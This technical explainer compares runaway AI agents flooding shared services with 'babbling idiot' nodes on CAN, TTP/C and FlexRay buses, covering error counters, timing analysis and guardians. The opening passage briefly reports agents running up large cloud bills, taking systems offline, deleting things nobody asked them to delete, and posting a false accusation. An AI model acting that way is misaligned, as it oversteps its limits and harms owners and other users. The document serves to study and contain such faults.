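| Mail server | One person | Loss of the owner's mail server | Single test in the same study |
| Job queue | Many agents | Few of the agents' jobs accepted | Developer's own experiment, with figures from one run |

The DN42 bill is the best evidence that a single agent can do serious financial harm by accident, because other people saw the agent's requests as it made them and the sum is exact. The accounting case would matter more for shared infrastructure, because it affected people other than the owner, but the company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check it. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the same sum, but it also draws on Mandiant's report, so it doesn't independently confirm the accounting case.

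Incident counts are weak evidence of how common floods are. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection published by the data-security company Cyera, lists 30 incidents in which an agent's action took a system offline. That total combines services brought down by runaway loops with robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, and with cloud outages that agents caused by recreating resources. The most obvious pattern in the collection is coding agents deleting things nobody told them to delete.

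Such collections are also likely to miss floods that harm other agents. An owner whose agent runs up a large bill has a dated record of the amount, but someone whose agent has slowed down may blame the service or the model. The known cases may therefore exaggerate how often only the owner is harmed.

In the cases in the table, nobody measured how much work healthy agents completed before and during one agent's flood. Zhou and colleagues came closer, but their blocking attack spread from agent to agent, so it doesn't show what happens when one sender uses up a service that uninfected agents need. In the Microsoft Research test, agents other than the one that posted the false accusation wrote most of the comments under it.

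Zhang and Wang's surge tests did not include agents that wait for each reply before continuing. The losses given for the nineteen healthy agents in the search example are therefore estimates from queueing arithmetic, and real agents could lose more or less depending on how they respond to delays and refusals.

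## How does a CAN bus handle a node that sends too much?

The Controller Area Network (CAN), the shared bus in most cars, is more predictable than a group of AI agents. Engineers can calculate the longest delay for any message, as long as no node sends more often than planned. CAN also has rules that make a faulty node disconnect itself, but they are triggered only by errors. A node that sends correct messages without pause therefore stays connected and can shut out all the others.

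Bosch began developing CAN in 1983. *Controller Area Network (CAN) schedulability analysis* (Davis, Burns and colleagues, 2007) reports that Mercedes was the first carmaker to use it in a production car, in 1991, and that by 2007 chipmakers were producing more than 400 million microcontrollers with CAN every year. Each node controls a part of the car, such as the engine, the brakes or the windows. A Volkswagen Passat of that period had about 45 nodes on several buses.

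### The lowest number goes first

CAN messages travel in frames that each hold up to 8 bytes of data. Any node may start sending when the bus is free, so several may start at the same moment. Each frame begins with an identifier, a number that determines which frame goes first.

Bosch's *CAN Specification* (1991) defines two kinds of bit, dominant (normally a 0) and recessive (normally a 1). If nodes send different bits at the same time, the bus carries the dominant one. Every sender compares its own bit with the bit on the bus. A node that sends a recessive bit but reads a dominant one has lost the contest for the bus and stops sending immediately.

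Standard identifiers have 11 bits, but four are enough to show how this works. Suppose nodes A, B and C start together with the identifiers 0110, 0101 and 0100:

| Bit | A sends | B sends | C sends | Bus carries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | All continue |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | All continue |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A stops |
| 4 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | B stops |

C then sends the rest of its frame. The contest, called arbitration, adds no delay because the bits that reached the bus were C's. A and B try again when the bus is next free.

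The lowest identifier always wins, so the identifier also sets the message's priority. Priority doesn't let a node interrupt a frame already on the bus, so even the most urgent message may have to wait for one frame to finish.

A CAN frame's identifier names a kind of data, such as wheel speed, and the frame contains no station address. Engineers can therefore add a node without changing the others. But nothing in the frame proves which node sent it.

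### What the error counters catch

Each node keeps two counts, one for errors while sending and one for errors while receiving. A failed transmission normally adds 8 to the transmit count, and a successful one subtracts 1 unless the count is already zero. The counts determine what the node may do:

| Counts | State | What the node may do |
|---|---|---|
| Both 127 or below | Error-active | Send normally, and destroy any frame in which it detects an error |
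| Either 128 or above | Error-passive | Send with an extra pause after each frame, but not destroy other nodes' frames |
| Transmit count 256 or above | Bus-off | Nothing |

An error-active node destroys a frame by sending six dominant bits in a row. No correct frame contains such a run, because in most of the frame the sender inserts an opposite bit after every five equal ones. All the nodes therefore detect the error and discard the frame, and its sender retransmits it. An error-passive node can send only six recessive bits, which have no effect on other nodes' dominant bits.

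A node that keeps sending malformed frames soon removes itself from the bus. Its transmit count reaches 128 after 16 consecutive failures and 256, the point of removal, after 32. Engine and chassis networks typically run at 500 kbit/s, so one bit takes 2 microseconds. The longest standard frame takes 135 bits, including the inserted bits and the required gap before the next frame, and handling an error takes up to 31 more. If no other traffic intervenes, the node is off the bus within about 11 milliseconds.

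The receive count limits a different fault, in which a node reports errors in frames that every other node received correctly. Each false alarm adds 1 to the faulty node's receive count, and another 8 if the other nodes react only after it does. At 9 points each, fifteen false alarms in a row make the node error-passive, and it can no longer spoil the other nodes' frames.

A node in bus-off may rejoin, with both counts at zero, once it has detected 11 recessive bits in a row 128 times. At 500 kbit/s, this takes 2.8 milliseconds on a silent bus and up to about 35 milliseconds on a completely full one, because each frame and the gap after it together end with exactly 11 recessive bits. The node doesn't have to be repaired first. If its controller, the chip that runs the protocol, rejoins automatically, a permanently broken node could repeat the whole cycle more than twenty times a second.

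A node can also make a fair number of errors and normally stay connected. If one transmission in ten fails, the transmit count rises by 8 and falls by 9 over ten attempts. The count climbs steadily only when more than one attempt in nine fails. This tolerance keeps a brief burst of interference from disabling a healthy node, but it also lets a node waste a tenth of its transmissions indefinitely.

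### Correct frames without end

Now suppose that a program error makes a node send correct frames back to back, using the lowest identifier on the bus. At 500 kbit/s it can send

500,000 / 135 ≈ 3,700 frames per second,

which uses the entire bus. It wins every arbitration, so no other node sends anything.

Each of those frames is sent successfully, so each subtracts 1 from the node's transmit error count. Even if the node started at 127, its count would reach zero in 34 milliseconds. The other nodes' counts don't rise either, because losing arbitration is not an error. The counters therefore show no sign of a problem.

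CAN has a rule that would limit a flooding node, but it applies only to nodes with a high error count, called error-passive nodes. An error-passive node must wait for eight extra bits after each frame it sends, and any other node with a frame waiting can start sending during that pause. If the rule applied to the flooding node, that node could take no more than every second frame while others were waiting.

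Navet and Simonot-Lion (2005), in *Fault Tolerant Services for Safe In-Car Embedded Systems*, say the main weakness is that each node must diagnose itself. In their example, a node sends a dominant bit continuously and blocks the bus completely. The node's error count should rise until the node disconnects itself, but the fault may lie in the circuits that do the counting or the disconnecting.

Bosch's rules can then disconnect the wrong node. If a healthy node is partway through sending a frame when the bus becomes stuck, it adds 8 to its transmit error count for roughly every eight dominant bits it detects. It disconnects itself after about half a millisecond, while the broken node stays connected.

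Engineers have proposed changes to the wiring that would isolate a stuck node. In CANcentrate, all nodes connect to a central hub that can diagnose and contain faults. In RedCAN, the bus forms a ring, and switches can exclude a faulty node or section. Navet and Simonot-Lion call both promising, but note that neither handles a node that sends correct frames more often than its designers intended.

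The looping agent in the twenty-agent example is a flooder of this kind. Its searches are all well formed, so a service that blocked senders only for making errors would never block it. If the service also used strict priority, as CAN does, the damage would depend on the looping agent's rank:

| How the service chooses | Looping agent's answers per second | Nineteen healthy agents' answers per second |
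|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 78 | 22 |
| Priority, looping agent first | 100 | 0 |
| Priority, looping agent tenth | 73 | 27, all for the nine agents above it |
| Priority, looping agent last | 43 | 57 |

A top-priority agent can take all the capacity by sending only 100 requests per second. If requests were dropped at random instead, the healthy agents would still get 36 answers per second at that rate.

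A flooder with the lowest priority doesn't stop the other agents from getting answers, but it does slow them slightly. The service is never idle, so each new request has to wait for the search already under way. In the M/M/1 model, which assumes random arrivals and service times, the healthy agents' average wait rises from 15 milliseconds to about 23. Strict priority therefore protects well against an agent already ranked last, but very poorly against a coordinator that ranks first because the others depend on it.

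### The longest time a message can wait

Before 1994, engineers had no general way to guarantee that a low-priority CAN message would arrive on time, so they tested extensively and typically kept the bus load at 30–40% of capacity or less. Tindell and Burns then published a method for calculating each message's worst-case response time, which let carmakers load the bus to around 80% and still guarantee that messages would meet their deadlines. Volvo used the method for its S80.

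For a message m, the worst-case response time is

R_m = J_m + w_m + C_m,

and the longest wait is

w_m = B_m + Σ ⌈(w_m + J_k + τ) / T_k⌉ × C_k,

where the sum runs over every message k with a higher priority than m, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R_m | Longest time from the event that triggers the message to its complete arrival |
| J_m, J_k | Queuing jitter: the longest time the node may take to put the message in its queue after the event |
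| w_m | Longest time the message can wait in the queue before its successful transmission starts |
| C_m, C_k | Longest time the frame takes to send |
| B_m | Longest lower-priority frame, which may already be on the bus |
| T_k | Shortest time between two events that trigger message k |
| τ | Time for one bit |

The rounded-up fraction is the number of frames of message k that can go ahead while m waits. Since w_m is on both sides of the equation, engineers start with w_m = B_m, calculate the right-hand side, put the result back in as w_m, and repeat until the result stops changing.

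Take a bus at 500 kbit/s on which every frame takes 0.27 milliseconds (135 bits). Message m is due every 10 milliseconds. Sixteen messages have higher priority and are each due every 5 milliseconds, at least one has lower priority, and there is no jitter. Starting from 0.27 milliseconds, the first step gives

w_m = 0.27 + 16 × 0.27 = 4.59 ms.

This is less than 5 milliseconds, so no higher-priority message gets a second turn and the answer stays the same. Message m arrives after at most 4.59 + 0.27 = 4.86 milliseconds.

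The formula also shows how a flood breaks the guarantee. If one of the sixteen nodes sends a new frame every 0.27 milliseconds, T_k equals C_k, and that node's term in the sum is always at least as large as w_m. Adding B_m and the other terms makes the right-hand side larger than w_m at every step, so the calculation never settles and message m may never be sent.

If a node floods the bus with the lowest-priority message, the guarantees for all other messages still hold. The flood can delay any of them by at most one frame, and B_m already includes that delay.

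Davis and colleagues found in 2007 that the original 1994 method could give false guarantees. Their example has three messages on a 125 kbit/s bus, where each frame takes 1 millisecond. Message A is due to be sent every 2.5 milliseconds, and B and C every 3.5. A has the highest priority and C the lowest. The 1994 method gives C a worst-case response time of 3 milliseconds, within its deadline of 3.25.

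That is correct for C's first frame, which runs from 2 to 3 milliseconds after all three messages join the queue. But A's second frame is ready at 2.5 milliseconds and has to wait for C to finish. This delays later frames, so C's second frame, ready at 3.5 milliseconds, doesn't finish until 7, which is 3.5 milliseconds later and past its deadline. If B and C were sent every 3.25 milliseconds, the three messages would need more than 100% of the bus's capacity, yet they would still pass the old method's test.

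The exact correction is to check every frame of m that could be sent before the backlog clears. If q is 0 for the first such frame, 1 for the second and so on, then

w_m(q) = B_m + q × C_m + Σ ⌈(w_m(q) + J_k + τ) / T_k⌉ × C_k

R_m(q) = J_m + w_m(q) − q × T_m + C_m,

and the worst-case response time is the largest R_m(q). A simpler test replaces B_m in the original formula with the larger of B_m and C_m. It is safe when no deadline is longer than the message's period, though it rejects some systems that would work.

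The original result still holds for any message if some lower-priority message is at least as long, as in the 500 kbit/s example. Davis and colleagues also showed that if engineers had allowed for even one transmission error, that margin covered the mistake in the original analysis while the bus ran without errors. Berisa, Panjevic and colleagues have since extended the analysis to CAN XL, a newer version with much longer frames.

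### A guardian that works out when frames are due

The response-time formula holds only if each node respects its T_k, and nothing in CAN enforces this. A guardian can enforce it, but only if it has the time at which each message is due. A bus with time slots has a timetable that lists these times, but on CAN the guardian has to infer them from earlier frames.

Broster and Burns described a way to do this in 2001 for messages due at regular intervals. Suppose the guardian is monitoring the message with the eighth-highest priority in the example, which is due every 5 milliseconds. This message can wait in its queue for at most Q = 2.16 milliseconds (the time needed to send one lower-priority frame and seven higher-priority ones).

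1. The guardian sees the first frame on the bus at 100 milliseconds. The frame may have been waiting for up to 2.16 milliseconds, so the node released it somewhere between 97.84 and 100.
2. The next release is therefore due between 102.84 and 105. A frame that appears before 102.84 is certainly early, and the guardian can reject it.
3. Suppose the node actually released the first frame at 100, so the next is due at 105. If the node is faulty and sends at 103, the guardian has to accept the frame, because a healthy node could have sent it at that time.
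4. The guardian then bars the next frame until 107.84, 5 milliseconds after the earliest time it had allowed.

The guardian has to let some early frames through, because from outside, an early frame can look exactly like an on-time frame that didn't have to queue. A stricter guardian would block healthy nodes. But the misbehaving node can get ahead of schedule by at most 2.16 milliseconds in total, not per frame, so over the long run it still sends no more than one frame every 5 milliseconds.

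The estimate also improves as the guardian observes more frames. If the node had released the second frame on time but it appeared at 106.5 because it had to queue, the guardian would calculate that the node had released it no earlier than 104.34. It would then bar the third frame until 109.34, only 0.66 milliseconds before the frame was due.

In the response-time formula, a frame that may come up to Q too early has the same effect as extra jitter, so engineers add Q to J_k for the suspect message. For message m in the example, the suspect message's fraction becomes

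(4.59 + 2.16 + 0.002) / 5 ≈ 1.35,

which rounds up to 2 instead of 1. One extra frame can now get ahead of m, and its worst-case response time rises from 4.86 to 5.13 milliseconds, or by about 6%. Without the guardian, the same faulty node could have kept m waiting forever.

How much early frames add to m's worst case depends on which message is suspect. The guardian is most precise about the nodes that could do the most harm, those sending the highest-priority messages. The highest-priority message never waits for more than a single frame, so Q is only 0.27 milliseconds, the fraction stays below 1, and its early frames would add nothing.

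The calculation assumes that only one node babbles. If all sixteen higher-priority messages could arrive early at the same time, m's calculated wait would exceed its 10-millisecond period. Designing for that case would require a much emptier bus.

In 2003 Broster and Burns applied the approach to CAN in detail. They concluded that the undetected frames have at most a small effect, and that accounting for it in the analysis adds an overhead "small enough to be of practical value".

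How much the guardian can stop depends on its position. A guardian that is another node on the bus can shut down the babbling node only after that node has sent an incorrect frame. If the circuit that drives the bus instead stays off until the node requests to send a particular message and the guardian permits it, the guardian can block the frame before it reaches any other node.

Broster and Burns listed weaknesses in their 2001 design. It assumes that the first message is correct, which a self-test at start-up could help to ensure. The guardian's separate clock also drifts from the node's, and synchronising the two creates a new connection through which a fault could spread.

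Time slots would remove much of this guesswork, but they may make the bus less tolerant of interference. Broster, Burns and Rodríguez-Navas (2005) calculated in *Timing Analysis of Real-Time Communication Under Electromagnetic Interference* that ordinary CAN may generally be more likely than TTCAN, a version with time slots, to deliver messages on time when interference corrupts frames. One likely reason is that ordinary CAN resends a damaged frame as soon as possible, whereas resending in a slotted system can run into another node's slot.

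### Broken hardware and broken programs

The guardian for FlexCAN, a CAN-based design for safety-critical systems, distinguishes hardware babbling from software babbling. In hardware babbling, a failed chip or circuit puts signals on the bus regardless of the protocol. In software babbling, the hardware works but a faulty program makes it send too often.

Detecting these two faults requires different information. A hub can detect a line stuck at the dominant level without any information about the car's messages. A guardian needs the expected frequency of each message to detect software babbling, as Broster and Burns's does. A looping AI agent is much closer to software babbling, since its requests follow the protocol and only their number is wrong.

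Counting a node's total traffic is a simpler way to detect both. *Monitor for Avionics CAN Bus Solutions* (2025), a US patent application, describes a device that measures how much bandwidth a node uses and resets the node if it uses more than expected. Such a monitor doesn't have to estimate when each frame is due, but it needs time to measure. If it took 10 milliseconds, a node on a 500 kbit/s bus could send 37 frames back to back before the reset. A reset may cure a program stuck in a loop, but it is unlikely to help if the same input sends it straight back.

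### Making a healthy node disconnect itself

CAN's counters are based on the assumption that a node whose frames keep failing is probably causing the failures. In 2016 Cho and Shin showed that an attacker who controls one node can exploit this by making its transmissions collide with a healthy node's frames. The healthy node detects errors and raises its own transmit error count. After enough collisions, it goes bus-off although nothing is wrong with it.

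The attack takes very little traffic, since 32 failures in a row are enough. A guardian that only measured bandwidth might miss it. One that approved each message before it went out could do better if it also refused any identifier that didn't belong to its node. Agent platforms could face a similar problem. If a platform suspended agents after repeated failed calls, an agent could get a rival suspended by making the rival's calls fail.

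Some defenses use CAN's own rules against the attacker. Olufowobi, Hounsinou and Bloom (2019), in *Controller Area Network Intrusion Prevention System Leveraging Fault Recovery*, built a detector node that uses CAN's fault recovery to return a compromised node to proper service. Other researchers have proposed relays along the bus so that a guardian can isolate a suspect node and still pass on legitimate traffic.

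A more aggressive defence sends frames that deliberately collide with the attacker's, to drive the attacking node off the bus. To make sure the frames collide, the defender may have to send so many that the bus load reaches 100%. During that time, the defender itself is flooding the bus that the healthy nodes use.

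## How does a time-triggered bus keep a faulty node silent outside its turn?

In the Time-Triggered Protocol (TTP/C), engineers decide before the system starts exactly when each node may send. A guardian therefore needs only a copy of this timetable and a clock to block transmissions outside a node's turn, whereas on CAN it has to infer from earlier frames when the next one is due.

TTP/C is the core of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for control systems that must keep working when parts fail. Kopetz and Bauer report that Honeywell selected it for flight control in 2000. Audi chose it the same year for future "drive-by-wire" cars, in which no mechanical linkage connects the steering wheel to the road wheels.

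### The timetable, the clock and the membership list

Engineers divide time into rounds and each round into slots. Every node has a slot in every round and must send a frame in it, even if it has no new data. A frame holds up to 240 bytes and travels over two separate channels, in case one fails.

All the nodes store the same timetable, so a frame's arrival time identifies its sender, and frames don't need an address. Rushby (2001) points out in *Bus Architectures For Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* that this also removes one way for a faulty node to pose as another.

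The timetable works only if the nodes agree on the time, but their clocks drift apart. Each node compares the moment a frame arrives with the moment it was due, which shows how far the sender's clock differs from its own. It then corrects its clock by an average that a few extreme readings can't distort. Suppose a node measures differences of −2, 0, 1, 3 and 500 microseconds, the last from a broken clock. The plain average is about 100. If the node discards the highest and lowest readings and takes the midpoint of the remaining range, 0 to 3, it gets 1.5.

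Each node also keeps a membership list of working nodes. If a node's slot passes without a correct frame, the others remove that node from their lists. The sender calculates each frame's checksum from the data, its own record of the time, and its membership list. A receiver with a different time or membership list gets a different checksum and discards the frame.

These lists matter most when a node has only partly failed. Kopetz and Bauer describe a car with a separate node for each brake. The right rear node can receive messages, but its outgoing link has failed. The other three treat it as failed and redistribute the braking force among themselves, while the right rear node detects no fault and keeps braking as before. TTP/C prevents this by making each node check, before it sends, that others acknowledged its previous frame and that it accepted more frames than it rejected in the last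 round. A node that fails either check stops sending.

In a correctly configured system, the membership service isolates a faulty node within two rounds. A cluster of ten nodes can complete a round in 250 microseconds, so this takes half a millisecond.

But a membership list can't stop a flood, because even if the healthy nodes all agree to ignore a babbling node, its signals still collide with theirs on the wire. The guardian is meant to keep those signals off the bus.

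### Five slots for each agent

Suppose the search service in the twenty-agent example gave each agent five evenly spaced slots per second. Each slot lasts 10 milliseconds and is long enough for one search, so the twenty agents' slots take up the whole capacity of 100. A gate in front of the service acts as the guardian and passes a request only in its sender's slot. The looping agent still sends 200 requests per second:

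| Per second | Random dropping | Five slots each |
|---|---|---|
| Looping agent's answers | 78 | 5 |
| Nineteen healthy agents' answers | 22 | 57 |
| Unused capacity | 0 | 38 |

The healthy agents use 57 of their 95 slots and leave 38 empty. They get an answer to every request, and still would if the looping agent sent 2,000 requests per second. The gate doesn't have to measure traffic or identify the faulty agent. It would also work if several agents looped at once, whereas Broster and Burns's calculation for CAN allowed for only one babbling node.

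*TTP* (Kopetz and Grünsteidl, 1994) illustrates the principle with the lifts in a tall building. An event-triggered controller reacts to every press of a call button, so it needs a special mechanism to protect it from too many presses. A time-triggered controller reads all the buttons once a second, so fifty presses of a button in that second count as one call, and no amount of pressing can overload the controller.

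### Guardians beside the node

In an early version of the protocol, Kopetz and Grünsteidl assumed that nodes were fail-silent, meaning that each delivers either correct results or nothing. Each node had to detect its own faults and switch itself off before it sent a wrong message. CAN's error counters depend on the same kind of self-diagnosis.

The experiments that convinced the designers to add a guardian tested this assumption by deliberately causing faults in prototypes. Kopetz gives rough results from several projects:

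| Protection against mistimed messages | Silent failures for each failure that was not silent |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Local guardian, beside the node | 1,000 |
| Central guardian, in the hub of the network | No failure of the second kind observed by 2004 |

The figures are orders of magnitude from separate projects, so they don't measure precisely how much each guardian helps, but they are useful for judging whether a design is good enough. Kopetz assumes that a node fails temporarily at most once in 1,000 hours. At that rate, an unguarded node would fail without falling silent about once in 50,000 hours, and a node with a local guardian about once in a million hours.

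Rushby says critical aircraft functions are usually required to fail less than once in a billion hours. If each non-silent failure brought down the bus, then even with the local guardian, the bus would fail a thousand times too often.

A local guardian sits between one node and one channel, and cuts the connection outside the node's slots. A node with two channels therefore needs two guardians. Kopetz and Bauer say full independence would take three chip packages, three clocks and three power supplies per node, which is too expensive for mass-market cars. Their prototype had the guardians on the same chip as the node, which they considered sufficient for systems that can stop safely after a fault, but not for those that have to keep running.

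Each local guardian shared a power supply as well as a chip with its node's controller, and it also depended on the controller for timing. According to Rushby, the guardians had their own clocks, but the method for synchronizing them needed too many resources to build into each guardian. They relied instead on a signal from the controller to mark the start of a frame, so a controller that sent the signal at the wrong time could make its own guardian mistime the frame.

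Physical damage was another weakness. A fire or impact at one node could also destroy its guardians and cut both channels, since both channels run past every node.

Honeywell avoided some of these compromises in SAFEbus, the bus inside a Boeing 777's information system. Each node has two separate interface units, and each acts as the other's guardian by controlling its access to the bus. Rushby puts the cost at a few hundred dollars per node.

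### Containing a fault and containing its message

Kopetz distinguishes a fault from an error, which is the wrong state or message that a fault produces. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in a node's memory, the node may send a frame at the wrong time. Separate power supplies and physical distance can stop the fault from damaging a second node, but they don't stop the mistimed frame from reaching it, because the bus is designed to carry frames between nodes.

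Error containment therefore needs at least two fault-containment regions, one for the sender and one for a detector placed between the sender and the other nodes. If both were in the same region, the fault that produces a bad message could also disable the detector that should block it.

Kopetz argues that a single chip can never provide both. Everything on a chip shares the same power supply, ground connection, timing source, material and manufacturing process, and occupies nearly the same space. Designers can eliminate some of these dependencies but not all.

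The same distinction applies to the search service. Running each agent on its own server would contain many faults, since a crash on one server would leave the other nineteen working, but it would not stop the looping agent from sending 200 requests per second. A request counter inside that agent's own program would not reliably stop it either, because the bug that causes the loop might also reset the counter.

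### Moving the guardian into the hub

In the later star design, each node has its own cable to each of two central hubs, one for each channel, and each hub contains a guardian for all the nodes. The guardians are located away from the nodes and share neither their power nor their clocks. This design is also cheaper than a bus on which every node has two separate local guardians, since ten nodes need 12 chip packages instead of 30.

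A central guardian can do more than open and close a connection. Pfeifer and von Henke (2007), in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*, describe how it turns arbitrary failures into ones that the protocol can handle:

| What the faulty node does | What the guardian does | What the other nodes receive |
|---|---|---|
| Sends outside its slot | Blocks the frame | Nothing from that node |
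| Starts too late within its slot | Closes the connection for that slot | Nothing |
| Sends a signal that breaks the encoding rules | Cuts the frame short | A damaged frame, which they all discard |
| Sends a wrong record of the time or the membership list | Cuts the frame short | A damaged frame, which they all discard |

In every case, the healthy nodes either receive nothing or all reject what they receive. They treat both outcomes as the node failing to send, which the membership service can handle.

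Failures that look different to different receivers are harder to handle. Engineers call a signal "slightly off specification" if it is just outside the permitted limits. Suppose frames may arrive up to 10 microseconds late. No receiver can measure that limit perfectly, so manufacturers build in a margin. Four receivers might then accept delays of up to 10.2, 10.4, 10.7 and 10.9 microseconds. All four are working correctly, because they accept everything they should. But if a frame arrives 10.5 microseconds late, two of them accept it and two reject it.

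In Kopetz's example, this frame is a command to brake. If the two left wheels accepted it and the two right wheels didn't, the car would turn.

Such a frame could also cause the membership service to exclude healthy nodes. Nodes that accepted the frame keep the sender on their membership lists, while nodes that rejected it remove the sender. The two groups then discard each other's frames, and the smaller group has to stop sending even though none of its nodes is faulty. On CAN, an attacker can similarly force a healthy node to stop sending by making its frames collide.

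The guardian has the length of each transmission in advance, so it can block any frame that starts too late to finish comfortably within its slot. It can also reshape a weak or badly timed signal so that all the receivers get a clear one. Rushby notes that a guardian needs its own power supply for this, because power faults are the most likely cause of weak signals. A broken guardian could make the signal worse, which is one reason to have two channels.

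These checks cover only the timing and form of a message, so a node that sends a wrong brake pressure in its own slot passes all of them. Similarly, the gate in the search example would let the looping agent fill its five slots with useless searches. To catch wrong values, bus designers run the same calculation on three nodes and take a majority vote.

### What the proof covers

Pfeifer and von Henke wrote a mathematical model of this communication and proved three properties with PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof:

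- **Validity:** if a healthy node sends a correct frame, all healthy receivers accept it.
- **Agreement:** if one healthy node accepts a frame, all healthy receivers do.
- **Authenticity:** a healthy node accepts a frame only from the node whose slot it is.

The initial proof of these properties covered a network without guardians and relied on optimistic assumptions about faulty nodes. For example, it assumed that a faulty node would leave at least one working channel alone outside its slot. A babbling idiot that sends on both channels violates this assumption, so the proof does not apply to it.

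Guardians remove the need to assume anything about how a faulty node behaves. The design relies instead on the assumptions that at least one channel has a working guardian in every slot, that guardians can't create frames themselves, and that a broken guardian passes nothing on.

Like the assumption that failed for nodes, that last assumption requires a broken device to fall silent. It is more plausible for a guardian, which only relays what others send, and a system with two central guardians has far fewer devices to check. But a guardian is not a trivial device, since Rushby describes the hub as basically a modified version of the controller in each node.

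Pfeifer and von Henke found that the same proof works for local guardians if they run the same checks. However, a channel then counts as healthy only if every local guardian on it is working, so with ten nodes, each channel depends on ten guardians instead of one.

The model also assumes that healthy nodes have synchronised clocks and agree on the membership list. Other researchers have separately verified the clock synchronisation and membership parts of the protocol. Both parts depend on faults being rare. Rushby says the architecture allows for a new faulty node only every two rounds, which gives the membership service time to exclude the previous one.

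The analysis does not cover design errors. Rushby explains that these architectures address physical faults, and that certification has to rule out errors in the design. If an engineer gave a node the wrong slots in the timetable, both guardians would enforce the mistake.

### A gap in FlexRay's guardian

FlexRay, a bus developed by a group of carmakers and suppliers, divides each cycle into two parts. The first has fixed slots, each belonging to one node. The second, called the dynamic window, consists of very short, numbered "minislots". When a node's number comes up, it may start a frame of variable length, and the count pauses until the frame ends. If the node has nothing to send, the next number comes up almost immediately, so little time is wasted.

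This flexibility makes the guardian's task harder, because when a node may send depends on what the nodes before it sent. The consortium's preliminary design for a local guardian avoided the problem by opening the connection for the whole dynamic window.

Lari, Dehbashi and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Babbling Idiot Failures in FlexRay-Based Networkes*, measured the consequences in a simulated network of four nodes on one bus. They flipped single bits in one node's communication controller and watched for the next three cycles, including the one with the fault, to see whether the node's transmissions collided with those of others. They did this 35,680 times for each of three designs:

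| Part of the controller with the fault | Faults | Babbling without a guardian | Babbling with the specified guardian | Babbling with an improved guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock synchronisation | 12,480 | 1,007 | 125 | 0 |
| Encoding and decoding | 9,300 | 157 | 75 | 0 |
| Interface with the host computer | 7,000 | 355 | 17 | 0 |
| Bus access | 4,100 | 113 | 51 | 0 |
| Control of operating modes | 2,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
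| **All parts** | **35,680** | **1,632 (4.57%)** | **268 (0.75%)** | **0** |

Clock faults caused most of the babbling, which makes sense on a bus where the time determines whose turn it is. The specified guardian prevented 88% of those cases, partly because it has its own clock. It prevented only about half of the cases that began in the encoding or bus-access parts. All the remaining failures occurred in the dynamic window.

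The improved guardian has a list of the node's numbers in the dynamic window and counts minislots as the nodes do. It opens the connection when the count reaches one of those numbers. If the node starts a frame, the guardian closes the connection at the first slot boundary after the frame ends. If the node sends nothing, the guardian closes the connection at the end of the minislot.

This removed all the babbling in the simulation. Lari and colleagues injected faults only into the node's controller, never the guardian, so their result shows that the guardian had the right rules but is no evidence about faults that disable a node and its guardian together. Zero failures in 35,680 trials would suggest a true failure rate below about one in 12,000 if the injected faults had been a random sample of those that occur in practice.

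Start-up poses another problem, because a timetable is of little use until the nodes share a clock. Kordes, Vermeulen and colleagues describe a FlexRay node that repeatedly begins the start-up sequence and then resets itself (*Startup error detection and containment*). The other nodes give way to it each time, so the network may never start.

Kordes and colleagues designed central and local guardians that recognise this pattern. In simulations of the central version, the network started once the guardian had blocked the faulty node's branch (its cable to the hub). The guardian could then safely readmit the resetting node, but not a node that was still babbling, because the network didn't work properly with that node connected.

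Locating a fault took much more hardware than detecting it. The circuit for detecting babbling occupied about 0.4% of the central guardian's chip area, while the circuits for identifying the faulty branch occupied almost 20%. A local guardian doesn't need the identification circuits because it monitors only one node. A central guardian also has to block a whole branch at a time, which disconnects any healthy nodes on that branch.

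### What fixed slots cost

When all twenty agents behave normally, they send 60 requests per second in total, which leaves 40% of the search service's capacity idle with or without a timetable. The disadvantage of slots is that a busy agent can't use that idle capacity. It is limited to five requests per second, whereas without slots it could send 43 before the service had to refuse any.

Requests also wait longer. If an agent's requests arrive at random and its slots come every T seconds, the average wait for a slot is

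W = T / (2(1 − ρ)),

where ρ is the share of its own slots that the agent uses. Each agent has a slot every 0.2 seconds and uses three out of five, so the average wait is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 seconds. In the M/M/1 model of the shared queue, it was 15 milliseconds. The longer wait has one advantage, which is that nothing the other agents do can change it.

Bursts have the longest delays. If an agent needs 20 searches at once, the last one starts almost four seconds later, even if nobody else is using the service. An otherwise empty shared queue would finish all 20 in about a fifth of a second.

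Control systems avoid much of this delay because engineers can plan the work around the timetable. In an example from Kopetz and Grünsteidl, a full round takes 1.92 milliseconds, but a node reads its sensor just before its slot, so the data is only about 0.1 milliseconds old when the node sends it. An agent that chooses each search after reading the last result can't plan ahead this way.

A slot must also be long enough for the longest request its owner may send. The example assumes that every search fits into 10 milliseconds. If a few searches took 50 milliseconds, every slot would have to be that long. The service could then offer only 20 slots per second, or one per agent, and no agent could send its usual three requests. Real buses also need gaps between frames, because clocks never agree perfectly. Kopetz and Bauer allow about 5 microseconds between 20-microsecond frames, so even a full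 timetable uses only 80% of the time.

A timetable can also save capacity, since frames don't have to include labels for their sender or contents. Kopetz and Grünsteidl found that eight nodes sending two short messages each needed 480 bits with TTP and 1,008 with CAN. But TTP uses the same amount whether or not the nodes have anything new to send, so the advantage shrinks or disappears when they are mostly quiet.

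Engineers can make the timetable less rigid by giving a busy node several slots per round or reserving part of each frame for occasional messages. Elmenreich and Ipp, in *Introduction to TTP/C and TTP/A*, acknowledge that reserving this space separately for each node is less efficient than letting nodes share it. However, separate reservations mean a faulty node can never take a healthy node's space. Elmenreich and Ipp report that large car manufacturers found the arrangement satisfactory, and that a standard diagnostic protocol needed as little as 0.8% of a 10 Mbit/s network.

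*The Time-Triggered Ethernet (TTE) Design* (Kopetz, Ademaj and colleagues, 2005) proposes carrying both kinds of traffic on one network.

Fixed membership is harder to relax. In TTP, adding a node means producing a new timetable and checking in advance that every message still meets its deadline. The nodes can switch quickly between timetables that engineers have already prepared, such as one for normal operation and one for emergencies. In the format that Kopetz and Grünsteidl describe, the nodes can switch from each timetable to up to seven others. The search service's operators could prepare timetables for 20, 30 and 40 agents, but an agent they hadn't planned for would get no slots.

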